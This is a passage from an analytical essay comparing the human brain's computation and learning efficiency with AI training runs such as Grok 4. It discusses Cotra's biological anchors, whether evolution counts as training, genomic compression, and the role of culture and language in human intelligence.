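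The hardware part of the argument compares the brain with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which performs 450 × 10^15 FLOP/s on about 30 megawatts, or 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would be about 3,000 times more energy-efficient. But brains run on food. Crops capture about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, and animals pass on about a tenth of the energy they eat, while a good solar panel captures 20% and the grid loses a tenth of that. The argument's conclusion is that brains and computers are about equally efficient per joule of sunlight.

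The food correction closes less of the gap than they claim. On their own percentages, it is a factor of 18 for someone who eats only plants and 180 for someone who eats only meat, neither of which cancels the factor of 3,000. Losses in digestion also don't make the brain itself less efficient, just as a poor solar panel doesn't make the processor it powers less efficient. Sunlight matters when comparing the cost of workers with the cost of machines, but it has no bearing on how the brain learns.

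On the other hand, Fugaku is a poor stand-in for an AI data centre. It uses general-purpose processors and does its headline arithmetic at high precision, and an H100 performs about 90 times as many operations per joule. That correction helps the writers' conclusion far more than the food does. (They also treat evolution as the brain's training, which would make the brain look extremely wasteful. The next section takes that up.)

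At the central estimate, the brain keeps a 20- to 110-fold hardware advantage, but this has little practical importance. An H100 at full power, including its share of cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.7 kilowatts, which costs 14 to 34 cents an hour. If a chip like that could do a person's job, the brain's lower electricity use would not be a reason to avoid using the chip.

### How the algorithmic gap depends on the brain estimate

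The factor of 500 is only as good as the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s behind it. The previous section's estimates run from 10^13 to above 10^21, and the gap moves in proportion:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic gap | Time a brain would take to perform Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 | 1.6 million years |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 | 16,000 years |
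| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 | 160 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | reversed: the brain uses 2,000 times more | 6 days |

If the brain performs 10^13 or 10^15 FLOP/s, there is plenty of room for a better algorithm. At 10^17, the argument that the brain shows such room is close to failing, because Grok 4's training used only about five times as much computation as a brain performs in thirty years. That factor is within the error of the Grok 4 estimate and smaller than several of the adjustments one could reasonably make for the differences between a person and a model. The gap closes at 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 10^21, a thirty-year-old has had 2,000 times as much computation to learn with as Grok 4 had, so the brain would be evidence that general intelligence requires a lot of computation.

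Even then, a more efficient algorithm might exist, since none of these figures is a minimum. But the brain, the argument's main evidence, would no longer be a reason to expect one.

A gap of a few hundred is a fair but very uncertain central guess. Carlsmith's central estimate puts the gap at 500, and he thinks figures beyond the last row of the table are unlikely. Byrnes's upper limit gives a gap of at least 5,000. AI Impacts' range, the least reliable of the three, gives a gap from less than 2 to 50.

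### Which model, and which computation

The AI side of the comparison is also uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. AI companies have probably gone well beyond it without publishing figures. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that pace after July 2025, they would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026, and the gap at the central brain estimate would be closer to 4,000.

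The gap is smaller for other models. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 FLOP, which makes the gap a factor of 100. A company's newest model isn't always its largest training run. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI infers the training compute of some language models from benchmark scores because their developers disclose so little. That method cannot detect a better algorithm, because it treats any improvement in capability as extra computation. The Grok 4 estimate does not have this problem because it is based on how many chips xAI used and for how long.

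All these figures count only the final training run. Before it, a company trains many experimental models and abandons most of them. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up less than a quarter of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent on research computing. Adding the experiments would make the gap at least four times larger. But developers use the experiments to find an algorithm worth training, and evolution did that for the brain, so a comparison that includes the experiments should also include evolution.

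### A person and a model are different products

The comparison also ignores that AI models end up with much broader knowledge than a person does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that the best language models of early 2023 had more general knowledge than any living person, and models have learned a great deal since. A thirty-year-old doctor knows medicine and perhaps two languages, while a frontier model can discuss medicine, tax law, medieval history and organic chemistry in dozens of languages.

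If it took 500 specialists to match that range, raising them would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the central estimate, the same as training Grok 4, and there would be no gap. The number 500 is made up, but it isn't absurd.

The usual reply is that those 500 people duplicate most of one another's learning. Each of them has to learn to see, walk and talk before learning a specialty such as tax law, so the total overstates what the specialised knowledge requires. Breadth of knowledge is also a questionable measure of intelligence, since knowing Welsh, for example, is little evidence that a model can run a business.

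Other adjustments widen the gap. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and keeping track of other people, and an LLM that works with text does little of this. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and abstract thought, as Byrnes assumes in his comparison with GPT-3, a person uses closer to 10^23 FLOP for the kind of work an LLM does, and the gap grows to a factor of 5,000. People can also carry out long projects that models have struggled with. Byrnes's example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no outside help, which he thought was far beyond any AI in 2025. But very few people can do that either, and most employees have a manager who sets their tasks. AI has also improved a lot since he wrote.

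Comparisons with human champions must also account for selection. One training run of DeepMind's program MuZero yields a player of world-champion strength at Go. Among people, tens of thousands of children study at full-time Go schools for every one who becomes world champion, so a single champion's upbringing understates the training needed to produce one. But the children who fail can still do other jobs, while MuZero plays board games. Skills that nearly everyone acquires, such as speaking a language or recognising a cup, need no such correction.

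Software can also be copied, an advantage Moravec pointed out in 1998. If a company ran more than 56,000 copies of Grok 4, each doing a different person's work, the training energy per copy would be lower than the brain's.

That is a strong point about economics, but it is a weak objection to the argument from the brain, because a company could just as easily copy a program that learned the way the brain does. The argument is about how much computation it takes to produce one generally capable mind. The differences in knowledge and skill are directly relevant to that question, and because they push the gap in both directions by factors of ten or more, the figure of 500 can't precisely measure how much better the brain's algorithm is.

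### What a lifetime's computation costs

One way around the problem is to fix the amount of computation and ask what it can achieve. By one 2025 estimate, a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a lifetime's worth for a brain at 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, costs roughly $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Epoch AI's figures support this. It puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. At the same cost per FLOP, a run 500 times smaller, at the central lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $1 million, and 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $300,000. *Trends in AI* reports that computing power per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Five more years at that rate would reduce $200,000 to about $27,000, but the slower long-run trend, a doubling every two and a half years, would reduce it only to $50,000.

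Large companies can afford hundreds of such runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site could complete more than twenty a month. At the central estimate, each run equals about twenty lifetimes of computation, so the site could do over 400 lifetimes of computation a month.

So if the brain's compute is near 10^15 FLOP/s or lower, money and chips probably aren't what prevents researchers from developing an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a training run using a human lifetime's worth of compute would cost about $100 million, which only large companies and governments could afford. Cotra's Biological Anchors report used lifetime compute as one way to estimate when transformative AI might become affordable. As of 2025, that estimate placed most of its probability within the following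 ten years.

By 2020, OpenAI had already done a training run of this size, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs but could not do a job that a competent adult could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. At that rate, GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2022, would need about 2.5 × 10^23 in 2026. A lifetime's computation would then be enough to train a model about as good as GPT-4, which has more knowledge than any adult but is much worse at learning a new job.

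That comparison still favours the brain, and it avoids taking a ratio between two different kinds of mind. It also gives some evidence about how hard the better algorithm is to find. Lifetime-scale experiments have been possible since at least 2020, and nobody has publicly shown one that produced anything like a capable adult. But for most of that time they cost millions of dollars each, so only a few companies could afford to try unusual ideas at that scale, and those companies were mostly building larger LLMs.

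## Should evolution count as part of the brain's training?

The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime counts only computation after birth, and many critics think the count should start far earlier. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, and all that time natural selection has kept the nervous systems that worked. On this view, a newborn's brain is like an AI model that has already been trained, and childhood is like fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a trained model to a new job. Counting only the fine-tuning would greatly understate the compute used to train the model.

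If the critics are right, the algorithmic gap from the previous section disappears, because the brain's training then took vastly more compute than any AI company has used.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put numbers on both ways of counting. She wanted to know how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train transformative AI (TAI), a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six reference points, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right:

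| Anchor | What sets the figure | Training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24, raised to 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, short tasks | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with one adjustable setting per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, medium tasks | The same as for short tasks, but with tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
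| Network, long tasks | The same, with tasks of weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would fall short.

The lifetime figure is 10^24 FLOP, from 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^9 seconds. Cotra raised it a thousandfold because the AI of 2020 learned much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Another reason was that she thought babies might be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She then raised the median again, to 10^28 FLOP, because some company would probably have trained such a system already if much less were enough.

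For the genome anchor, she multiplied the computation per second by the length of each training example and by the number of examples. She assumed 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. Each example lasts about five years on average, because a genome's success in natural selection depends on how an animal's life turns out. The number of examples depends on the number of adjustable settings, or parameters, which she set at 750 million. Her median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP corresponds to two or three examples per parameter.

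Evolution's total comes mostly from worms. Cotra took 10^16 seconds of evolution and assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10,000 FLOP/s. Some 10^21 of these are alive at any moment, which gives 10^25 FLOP/s for all of them and 10^41 FLOP in total. (By the same reckoning, the seven billion people alive when she wrote managed 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than the worms.)

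The compute estimates for a human lifetime and for evolution differ by 17 orders of magnitude, far more than any plausible disagreement about synapses. Grok 4's training used about 500 lifetimes of compute, or one part in 200 trillion of evolution's total.

The total for evolution is very rough. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) collects the criticisms. Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle to convert the sunlight that reaches the Earth into computation and got 10^45 FLOP. He also pointed out that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. If most planets like ours never evolve it, our own history understates the compute typically needed, by up to a factor of a million. Marius Hobbhahn argued in the opposite direction, that evolution is an inefficient search, and would cut the anchor's probability to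 3%. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) notes that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the environment the animals lived in.

Cotra herself thought engineers could do much better than evolution. Populations are as large as their habitat allows, regardless of how many animals an efficient search would need, and survival is a very noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If AI training needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Holden Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on a forecast. The evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP makes most sense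 as a generous upper limit.

### Did evolution train the weights or find the algorithm?

Whether to count evolution's compute as part of the brain's training depends on what evolution did. It may have trained the brain's weights, so that a baby inherits a mostly finished network, or it may have searched for an architecture and a learning rule that each baby uses to learn its own weights.

If evolution trained the brain's weights, engineers would have to reproduce that training, and the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime would cover only the last stage. But if evolution found a learning algorithm, its 10^41 FLOP is more like compute used for research. Anyone who has the algorithm needs only the lifetime's compute, just as a company that copies a rival's published method doesn't have to repeat the rival's failed experiments.

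The genome's small size is good evidence that it does not store the brain's weights. Each position in DNA holds one of four chemical bases, which is two bits of information, and Cotra puts the whole human genome at 750 megabytes. Much of it has nothing to do with the brain, and a mouse's genome is about the same size.

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and even at the lower count the genome has only one bit for every 17,000 of them. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full list of the cortex's connections would need at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome holds. It takes about 33 bits to name one neuron among ten billion, and each neuron has thousands of connections. The genome of the nematode *C. elegans* is large enough to hold a complete wiring table. It contains some 200 million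 bits, and the table for the worm's 302 neurons needs at most about 90,000.

Evolution can't have passed down a human brain's weights one by one, because the genome is too small to list them, but it could have passed down rules that generate them. As Shuvaev and colleagues point out, an instruction as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size, and the genome's 750 megabytes have room for much subtler instructions. Neuroscientists disagree about how much such rules determine before learning starts.

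### A uniform cortex

Byrnes thinks the rules determine very little in the cortex. If the cortex runs one learning algorithm from a random start, as he argues in *Foom & Doom 1*, nearly all the knowledge in an adult's cortex came from that adult's experience. For readers who doubt this, he makes the weaker claim that the brain's whole algorithm, including its instincts, has to be simple enough to fit in the genome.

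He adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people's inventions have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. The point about inventions is the best argument on his side, because natural selection can't have stored solutions to problems that none of our ancestors faced. People must have learned rocketry with something more general.

Experiments on rewired brains support the idea that the cortex is much the same throughout. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. The animals' auditory cortex developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. When signals from a light reached only this region, the ferrets responded as if they saw the light. Similarly, in people who lose their sight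 very early, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and magnetic pulses that disrupt it make them misread the dots. Neuroscientists call this cross-modal plasticity.

These results show that a patch of cortex takes on different work when it receives different input. They are weaker evidence that the patch starts out random, because rewiring would give much the same outcome if evolution had built the same elaborate starting structure into every region. The map of angles in the rewired ferrets was also less orderly than a normal one. This may be because the auditory cortex has some structure of its own, or because the rerouting degraded the signal.

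### Zador's case for innate structure

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that a cleverer learning algorithm can't fully explain why animals need so few labelled examples, because many animals have hardly any time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and newly hatched spiders are ready to hunt. Many AI researchers infer that the brain must have such an algorithm, probably one that works without labels, from the same contrast that motivates the argument from efficiency. One image system trained on ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for about a year to get that many answers.

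Zador's best example is the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of very different length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig the burrows of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from the mothers that raised them. Zador also explains why evolution would favour this. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to reach 98%, more of the first species will survive to breed.

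Innate structure also helps animals learn. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory, contains place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups form a map of such cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, though each map depends on where the rat has been. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them the first time they see one. People and other primates have an area of cortex specialised for faces, but each individual has to learn whose face is whose.

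Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's view. Spiders have no cortex, and the rat's hippocampus is not part of the neocortex, so neither example shows whether the neocortex starts out random. A monkey's preference for faces could come from an older part of the brain that merely directs its eyes. The face area is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view, since it lies in the cortex and appears in roughly the same place in different people. But Byrnes describes the neocortex as only "more or less" uniform, which allows for some differences between areas.

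Zador also makes a point that supports Byrnes. The basic organisation of the neocortex is about 100 million years old, whereas modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any principle a mouse's brain lacks. He concludes that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add once an AI has the abilities of a mouse. If he is right, most of what evolution contributed to the brain would be general and very old, and evolution would have had little time to write specifically human knowledge into the genome.

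### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues later tested whether a tiny "genome" can specify a network that works at birth. They used two artificial networks. The larger, which stood for the brain, classified images. The smaller stood for the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the larger network and computed how strongly to connect them. The large network learned its task for a few steps, the small one learned to reproduce the resulting weights, and the large one then started again from that reproduction. After many rounds, the researchers tested networks that the small one had generated, before any further training:

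| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Each task has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digits, the score fell to that level, which shows that the small network had stored a specific pattern of connections.

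This result is a good demonstration that a short description can carry a skill, but 322-fold compression is far less than the 100,000-fold or more that the human cortex would need. The researchers also had to train the large network on labelled images before the small one could generate a working classifier, and that training corresponds to the computation done by evolution.

The compressed networks also started at a higher score but then learned at the same rate as networks that started from nothing. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one did, as if it first had to forget the digits. Results were better between photographs and pictures of house numbers, where the first two generated layers sped up learning and the last two slowed it down. The general features in early layers seem to carry over to a new task, unlike the specialised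 ones in later layers.

If brains work in the same way, innate structure is a better explanation for a colt's ability to walk than for a person's ability to learn to program. But the researchers used small image classifiers and optimised them for performance before any training. Evolution could also have selected genomes for how well animals learn, which this experiment didn't try.

### Yudkowsky's reply, and how the forecast fared

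In his 2021 reply to Cotra, Yudkowsky put the compute needed for training somewhere between the figures for evolution and childhood. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten explains the argument in *Bio Anchors*. On his account, Moravec's forecasts failed because they left out training. He says evolution represents "blind chance eventually finding good things", while a child is an intelligent system that gets as much as it can from each experience. Yudkowsky expected new kinds of AI to move training from the evolutionary end of this range towards the childhood end.

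In his 2026 review at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast of the 2050s to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200%. Together with growth in spending and hardware, this meant that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, while her model and an updated version by Tom Davidson had predicted 3.6-fold. With the measured rates, Davidson's version predicts AGI in 2030.

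Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of how the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell over the years. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

Alexander finds that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050 but so far wrong about how it would arrive. As of February 2026, no new paradigm had replaced the one Cotra was extrapolating. Alexander also reports that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The evolution figure hardly affected the forecast, so the forecast's record can't show whether that figure is right.

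Some of Cotra's adjustments are also open to question. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a reader's objection that she estimated how far AI falls short of the brain by comparing human technology with things like kidneys and leaves, rather than by looking at the machine learning of 2020.

On Yudkowsky's scale, today's AI training is already near the childhood end, since Grok 4's total training compute is far closer to a human lifetime's than to evolution's. That comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it is, because Grok 4 isn't a human-level general intelligence and it learned from text that evolved brains wrote (discussed in the next section). Still, it seems unlikely that engineers need anything close to the compute evolution used.

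### What a short genome does not limit

The genome limits the brain's starting instructions to less than 750 megabytes, and the part that matters for intelligence is probably much smaller. Cells need their own chemistry to read those instructions, as a program needs a computer, but liver cells and mouse cells also have that machinery, so it is unlikely to explain general intelligence.

The length of the instructions is a poor guide to how hard they are to find. Even if checking a program took only one FLOP, evolution's 10^41 FLOP would cover only the programs up to 136 bits long, or about 17 characters of text. Evolution reached 750 megabytes of instructions because it kept partial successes and built on them. A person looking for the same algorithm also needs good partial successes, or else enough understanding to skip most of the search.

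Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything as compact as a genome. Ordinary networks use each parameter in 1 to 100 operations per step, but a brain-sized network with 750 million parameters would have to use each one in millions. To build it, researchers would have to work out how DNA specifies a brain or invent something equally good. Even then, it isn't clear that gradient descent, the standard training method, could train such a network, because it might stall or need far more data.

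She also suggested a test. If the size of the genome set the cost of learning to learn, she calculated, about $2.25 million would train a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games as fast as people do. Nobody had such a network in 2020 despite various attempts, and she counted this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. (A later section looks at what newer systems can do.)

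But engineers don't need a design as compact as evolution's. Any algorithm that learns about as well would do, even if it took up a thousand times as much space as the genome, because it doesn't have to fit inside an egg cell.

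## How much of human intelligence comes from culture and upbringing?

Even a learning algorithm as good as the brain's would need something to learn from. A person who grew up alone would never become a scientist, because scientists rely on a language, a number system and methods that other people worked out over thousands of generations, which they spend about twenty years learning from parents and teachers. Critics conclude that one lifetime's experience is a misleading measure of what it takes to produce a capable adult.

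The objection comes from research on cultural evolution, the idea that skills and customs accumulate and improve as each generation learns from the last. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that humans may be smarter than other animals, but none of us could work out alone everything we need to survive in even one habitat.

### Starving explorers and forgotten kayaks

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, led a large, well-equipped expedition in search of the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped it for two winters, and all 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. In *Culture: the Engine of Human Adaptation*, Boyd notes that the Central Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes other stranded explorers who couldn't hunt, find water or make fire in places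 where foragers had lived for centuries.

These stories are weaker evidence than they look because starving men have little time to experiment. The Inughuit of north-west Greenland are a better case because they had lived in their region for generations. According to *Introducing the North Water*, by 1817 they no longer had bows, fishing spears or kayaks. Visitors counted 140 people in the whole region in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s, though foreign diseases probably explain part of the decline. *Living in an oasis* dates the arrival of Qillarsuaq and other migrants from Baffin Island to about the same time. One of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that they had taught the Inughuit to shoot reindeer, spear salmon and build kayaks. Reindeer and salmon had been plentiful all along. So for more than forty years, a community with ordinary human brains and a strong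 reason to want more food did not reinvent tools that its ancestors had used.

A hundred people contain few inventors, and cultural evolutionists think that numbers matter a great deal. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, say that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce better adaptations than any single genius could. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that the Norse settlement in Greenland, with several thousand people at its peak, may have been too small to keep its specialised skills alive after it lost contact with other Norse populations. (That is one of many explanations for its collapse.)

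Some useful knowledge survives only because people copy it without understanding it. Long leaching and toasting remove the cyanide from bitter manioc, a root crop. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can cause harm over years, so a clever cook who tested each step and dropped the ones that seemed to do nothing would slowly poison the family.

### Toddlers and apes

If much of human intelligence comes from culture, the main difference between people and other apes might be a talent for learning from others. To test this idea, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The tasks took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days. Some were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing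 quantities or using a stick to reach something. The others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding a hint about where a reward was.

| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The pattern of scores matters, but the absolute scores mean little because guessing would succeed a third or half of the time on some tasks. If the human brain, which is about three times the size of an ape's, simply gave people more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task. The researchers concluded that people have special skills for absorbing their group's knowledge, and that a child who grew up outside any culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills".

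The experiment is good evidence that children have a large head start in social learning, but it doesn't rule out that they also have a better general learning algorithm. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their learning ahead of them. A child who ties with a chimpanzee at two and a half could still be a far better learner. The children also did better on the three causality tasks that required a judgment before acting. The experimenters were all human, so the apes had to interpret the gestures and gaze of another species.

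### Growing up without a language

Nobody can ethically raise a child outside human culture, but some deaf people grow up without a language. They can't hear their family's speech, and no one around them knows a sign language, so they communicate with gestures they make up at home. Researchers call these people homesigners.

Their lives show how much a normal adult mind depends on language. Homesigners in Nicaragua who never went to school did not learn to recite a list of numbers, although they handle money and live in a society that counts. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, a study of deaf adult homesigners, found that years of watching other people interact did not teach them that someone can believe something untrue. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing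 children who got their first language late were worse at keeping track of small quantities. This was surprising because animals and infants can do this without language.

So a large part of what people think of as intelligence depends on input from others, though the reason is less clear. Growing up without language might leave a gap that a good learner could fill later, or it might change how the brain develops. Only the first explanation would apply straightforwardly to an AI, whose developers could choose what it learns and when.

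### The language that children invented

Advocates of the argument from the brain reply that people invented all of this culture, including farming and mathematics, with the same brain and without outside teaching. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes adds that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, and his main example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says an LLM, by contrast, would never start producing grammatical language if its training data contained none.

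Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. According to *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages*, a school opened in Managua in 1974 with 25 deaf students, and by 1983 the city's schools had more than 400, though *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense* puts the 1983 figure at 251. The lessons focused on lip-reading Spanish, but the children signed to each other on the school bus and in the playground, as *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes, and gradually settled on a shared vocabulary and consistent ways of using it.

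The children who arrived later changed the language. Signers can mark questions such as "who" or "where" by furrowing their brows. *From Seed to System* found that this became the dominant marker only with the second group of students, who had learned mainly from the first group and from each other. The researchers think it arose locally, because foreign sign languages had reached only a few people in the first group, and the furrow wasn't dominant in their signing. The younger children therefore ended up with more grammar than the first group had given them. This is the strongest part of Byrnes's case, because a system that only copied its input would not have added grammar.

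But the children developed their language together. The first group started out as homesigners, and homesigners who never join a deaf community develop only part of a language. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* calls their gestures an intermediate stage. For instance, Turkish homesigners usually described a movement with one gesture that showed both how something moved and where it went, or only where it went, whereas children who learn an established sign language string separate signs together. Byrnes's comparison with a single LLM is therefore a little unfair, since a single child doesn't invent a full language either. A fairer test would use a community of artificial learners with reasons to communicate.

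Language may also be unusually easy for people to invent, if evolution prepared the brain for it. The Nicaraguan children created a language in about a decade, while the Inughuit went for decades without reinventing the kayak. *The cultural niche* dates the human expansion across the globe to the last 60,000 years, or about 2,000 generations. Most of those generations had neither farming nor writing, and nearly all lived before modern science. People with the same brain design eventually invented all three, but it took an enormous number of them.

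### Should anyone add culture to the bill?

Those people did roughly 10^35 FLOP of computation in total, if about 100 billion people have ever lived and each used 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. That is 200 million times Grok 4's training compute, but only a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. The total far overstates the computation that went into invention, because most people spent their time growing food and learning what their neighbours already knew. But if even one part in ten thousand went into new ideas, that would be 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

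An AI company doesn't have to repeat this work, because people wrote down much of what they learned. LLMs, like children, learn from a record they didn't have to create. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Rochester, estimates that LLMs take in tens of thousands of lifetimes of reading. Both brains and AI therefore benefit from culture, and leaving it out of the comparison doesn't favour the brain.

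Teachers also add little computation. The lifetime figure already includes what a child's brain performs during lessons. A private tutor who did nothing else for twenty years would add about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the central estimate, which is less than one more lifetime of computation.

The cultural objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that a more efficient algorithm exists. It narrows the claim to an algorithm that reaches adult ability in one lifetime's computation when it has access to other people's knowledge. The objection is a bigger problem for claims about what happens after an AI catches up with people. Beyond that point the AI has no record to learn from, and past advances in human knowledge took many people and a lot of trial and error. A single human-level AI might add to knowledge no faster than a single scientist. Byrnes would answer that there won't be just one,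 since developers can run many fast copies.

### What an AI's upbringing could consist of

Children get more than text from culture. Adults can correct their mistakes and answer their questions, including ones that a book or web page doesn't cover because its author didn't expect them. In Byrnes's example, a person who doesn't understand Alice says "huh?", whereas an LLM in its main phase of training learns to predict what Alice says next.

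Children may not need much formal teaching, though. *Children and innovation* quotes an anthropologist who found that Netsilik children in the Canadian Arctic learned entirely by observation and imitation. Video could supply a lot of that experience. But Arctic children also had toys and could experiment with them, which is harder to get from a recording.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to be enough, with a little practice in the real world at the end. He notes that people adapt to virtual reality very quickly after a life in the real world. This only weakly supports his view, because it shows transfer from the real world to a virtual one, not the reverse.

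He does think that an AI might need something like an infant's interest in people. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he worries that a curious system without it might spend its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He proposes a built-in drive to attend to human speech, which he thinks would take only a simple program that recognises speech. He regards other social instincts as unnecessary, because high-functioning sociopaths lack many of them but still master language and science. That doesn't really answer Herrmann and colleagues, because their social tasks tested whether participants could learn from others, which sociopaths can do perfectly well.

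Live teaching by people would also be slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that it's hard to speed up people and their interactions. If an AI lived through its childhood 500 times faster than a person, a ten-second wait for a teacher's answer would feel like 83 minutes. Current LLMs could do much of the teaching instead, since they answer quickly and can serve many learners at once, but the student would pick up some of their mistakes.

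### Twenty years or two weeks

Byrnes predicts that training would take a couple of weeks. He assumes it would run more than 100 times faster than human development, through faster processing, learning in parallel and skipping parts of childhood that don't help. But a 100-fold speedup would only shorten twenty years to 73 days, and finishing in two weeks would require a speedup of about 520-fold.

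His 2021 calculation was more cautious. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, or about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. This assumes that engineers could split a brain-like algorithm across chips as easily as AlphaStar.

Splitting a brain simulation across chips could be difficult because neurons constantly signal to each other, and connections between chips are much slower than connections within them. AI Impacts' figures for the brain's communication suggested that a 2015 supercomputer couldn't have run a brain in real time. Byrnes replies that most of the brain's connections are short. If each of 400 chips simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay on one chip, and he estimates that traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the AI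 Impacts figure. He warns that he isn't an expert on parallel computing.

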